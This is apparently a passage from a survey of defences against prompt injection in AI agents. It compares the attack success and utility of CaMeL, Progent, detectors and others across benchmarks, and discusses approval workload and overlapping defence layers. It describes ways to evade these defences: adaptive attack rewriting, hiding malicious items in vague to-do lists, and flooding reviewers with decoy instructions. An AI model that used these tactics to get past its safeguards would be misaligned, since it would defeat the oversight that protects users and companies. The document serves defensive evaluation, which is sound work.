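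Hempel and colleagues ran every defence on AgentDojo with the same software. The AgentDyn and AutoDojo scores below come from the developers of those benchmarks. Each benchmark used a different model, so the fair comparisons are between defences in the same column:

| Defence | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1: attack success | Benign utility | AgentDyn, GPT-4o: attack success | Benign utility | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Benign utility |
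|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Marking outside text | 49.2% | 81.7% | 27.6% | 55.0% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Repeating the task | 44.6% | 87.6% | 31.2% | 63.3% | 36.3% | 59.6% |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |

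On AgentDojo, Progent is a better choice than the detector for most purposes, because it lets the agent do almost twice as much useful work at a similar attack success rate. CaMeL suits a company that cannot tolerate even a few successful attacks. KAIROS balanced security and utility better than any of these, with 2.7% attack success and 85.1% benign utility, though its own developers ran the comparison.

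They ranked the defences by *net resilient performance*:

benign utility × (1 − attack success rate).

This gives Progent 69.2, the undefended agent 43.8 and CaMeL 37.9. By this measure, a company would do better with no defence than with CaMeL, even though nearly half the attacks on the undefended agent succeed. The formula doesn't account for how much harm an attack does. A bank would probably accept many unfinished tasks to prevent one fraudulent payment, so it should look at the two rates separately.

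### Why CaMeL scored 38%

The CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, about twice the share it completed in this comparison. Harder tasks probably don't explain the gap, because the undefended agents scored almost the same in both tests (84% and 82.7%).

The choice of model probably matters a lot. Hempel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write CaMeL's programs and to read untrusted text. In the multi-agent tests described earlier, agents using CaMeL completed 38.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 73.2% with GPT-5.5. Those tests applied no policies to data, so GPT-4.1 struggled even without them, though dividing the work among several agents may have made the tasks harder.

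Hempel and colleagues also enforced CaMeL's security policies with nobody available to approve blocked actions. If a policy stopped a legitimate payment because the account number came from a file, the task failed, whereas in a real company the agent could have asked the user. The comparison does not separate the effects of the model, the policies and the missing approver.

### Open-ended tasks and adaptive attacks

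Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* with any of the four models tested. They designed every task so that the agent has to change its plan as it goes, which CaMeL's fixed program cannot do. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such changes.

AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions in outside text, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The injection detector flagged many of these as attacks, which left the agent unable to finish. With more tools to choose from, Progent's model often set the wrong permissions, and the mistakes built up until the agent had lost most of the tools it needed. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still completed only 25% of the tasks.

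Two other defences let agents complete more tasks. DRIFT, which makes a plan and uses a model to judge departures from it, completed 30.0% of tasks with GPT-4o, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to follow the user instead of instructions in outside data, completed 55.0%, but 9.0% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider this kind of training the more practical approach. But their test used only AgentDojo's stock attack, so it gives little evidence of how the trained model would cope with an attacker who adapts.

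*AutoDojo* shows that attacks can become more effective when a language model adapts them. PIGuard, another injection detector, blocked every stock attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Against DRIFT, rewriting raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. It did not noticeably help against Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models.

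The wording of the user's request also made a large difference. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when the user left the action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The attacker can then write an ordinary-looking to-do item, which is hard for a detector to recognise. Against Progent and DRIFT, attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases for both kinds of request. A company whose staff write vague requests will therefore probably get worse results from a detector than its average score suggests.

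A low attack success rate may also come from the model rather than the defence. Only 0.3% of stock attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence would look effective on that model.

### Counting approvals

Benign utility doesn't count the time people spend approving actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this omission exaggerates the drawbacks of strict defences. Researchers usually test a strict defence with nobody available to approve actions, and compare it with an undefended agent that can take any action without approval. Many products instead ask the user before every consequential action.

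They propose two measures. Let v(i) be the number of actions in task i that fail the policy check and so need a person's decision. For n tasks:

human-in-the-loop load = sum of v(i) over the completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(i) ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals.

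Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before the agent opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs to and what it will do next. These are the average results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks:

| Agent | Approvals in completed tasks | Completed with none | Completed with at most one | Completed with no limit |
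|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Context label | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The context label reduced approvals by about a fifth without losing any completed tasks. Comparing benign utility alone would not show this reduction. Prudentia's improvement is much larger, but it depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES needed 7.8, although Prudentia completed slightly more tasks overall.

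Some of the saving comes from asking the user to endorse a whole text instead of approving each action based on it. Suppose an email lists ten jobs. If the agent treats the email as untrusted, the user has to approve all ten actions. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email once, after which the agent trusts its contents. The user then makes one decision instead of ten, but it is a harder one, because overlooking a malicious line means authorising every action that follows from it.

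The load measures only the number of decisions, not how long they take or how often people get them wrong. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop every harmful action, which is very optimistic given how few testers did so in Anthropic's study of permission requests.

Planning around the policies also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about 3–5 US cents more per task than the plain context label. A 30-second approval costs 30 cents if the reviewer is paid $36 an hour, so the extra tokens pay for themselves if they save one approval in every six to ten tasks. With GPT-4o, Prudentia saved about one approval in every six tasks, so it roughly breaks even at that wage.

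### A day of approvals

A rough calculation can show whether a review process is realistic. In KAIROS's tests without attacks, fixed rules settled 83% of actions and left 17% for a judge. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, the same share needs review, and a person spends 30 seconds on each:

10,000 × 0.17 × 30 seconds = 51,000 seconds, or about 14 hours.

That would take nearly two full-time reviewers, each making about 850 decisions a day. In Anthropic's study, the refusal rate for dangerous commands fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so these reviewers would probably miss most attacks by the afternoon. Thirty seconds per decision is also optimistic when the reviewer has to open a log.

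Attacks increase the workload. KAIROS's rules settled only 72% of actions in the attacked runs, and at that rate the same company would need about 23 hours of review. An attacker could exploit this by planting many harmless but suspicious instructions and hiding a harmful one among them.

The company can reduce the load by writing better rules for its most common actions, or by using a language model as the first judge and passing only the difficult or irreversible cases to people. Progent's 6% should not replace the 17% in this calculation, because it is a share of rule changes, not of actions.

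### Two layers that miss the same attacks

Builders often add a second layer of defence to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two layers fail on the same cases:

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of A's misses that B also misses.

For illustration, suppose that each layer misses 10% of attacks:

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Attacks that get past both |
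|---|---|
| 10%, if the failures are independent | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100%, if both fail on the same cases | 10% |

The outage message is an example of the last row. A sandbox allows the agent to contact Slack, and a tool-call rule allows it to post in the engineers' channel. Both let the API key through, so the second layer adds no protection against this leak. A label on the log would help because it uses information that the other two checks lack.

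Two language models may also share weaknesses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers combined an attack on a model with a separate attack on its guard to get past both. Separate sandboxes can also fail together, as OpenAI's did through the shared package service.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, Progent let through about 2.5% of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-4o. If its failures were independent of the model's, adding it to Claude Sonnet 4 should have cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to about 0.2%. The measured rate was 0.5%. For Meta SecAlign, the expected rate was about 0.1% and the measured rate was 0.3%. Progent was still well worth adding to both models. The attacks that beat a more resistant model may also be harder for Progent to block, but the differences between the expected and measured rates amount to only a few cases.

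A builder can measure the overlap by running both layers on the same attacks and counting the cases that both miss. The test needs to record what each layer would have decided alone, because a log that stops at the first refusal cannot show the overlap.

False alarms add up too. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) warns that scores for single steps don't show how one refusal can end a whole task. If a check wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate actions, and every refusal ends the task, an agent would finish only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of tasks with 20 such actions. Adding a second check with the same error rate and independent mistakes would reduce this to about 13%. These figures are pessimistic because real agents can sometimes recover from a refusal, but a 5% false alarm rate can still be unacceptable for long tasks.

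### What the benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks in the comparison present each action as a named tool call, so they do not test scripts, which tool-call rules often cannot check. Progent and CaMeL might do worse on a real machine than in these tests, unless a sandbox also restricts what scripts can do.

The tasks are also short, averaging about 3.5 steps in AgentDojo and 7.1 in AgentDyn, while a coding agent may take hundreds. *AgentDoG2* (2026) points out that the places where an attacker can intervene change during a long task, as the agent finds new files, uses new tools and saves memories. A benchmark that fixes those places in advance can't test this. Short tasks also give labels, false alarms and approval requests less time to build up.

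The benchmarks also lack attacks in which each step is legitimate on its own, such as the repeated refund, so their scores may overstate how well defences that judge each call separately work.

Finally, most of the attackers know very little. AutoDojo's attacker, for example, does not know which defence the agent uses. According to *AutoDojo*, attackers with full knowledge of the defence, access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power have brought attack success back above 90% against many published defences. Few researchers have tested rule-based defences against similar attackers. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published adaptive test of such a defence, in which a single attack template failed to break Progent. That count leaves out AutoDojo's tests and three adaptive attacks by Shi and colleagues, none of which did much better against Progent. Even so, a handful of attacks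 is little evidence for trusting a defence with a company's payments.
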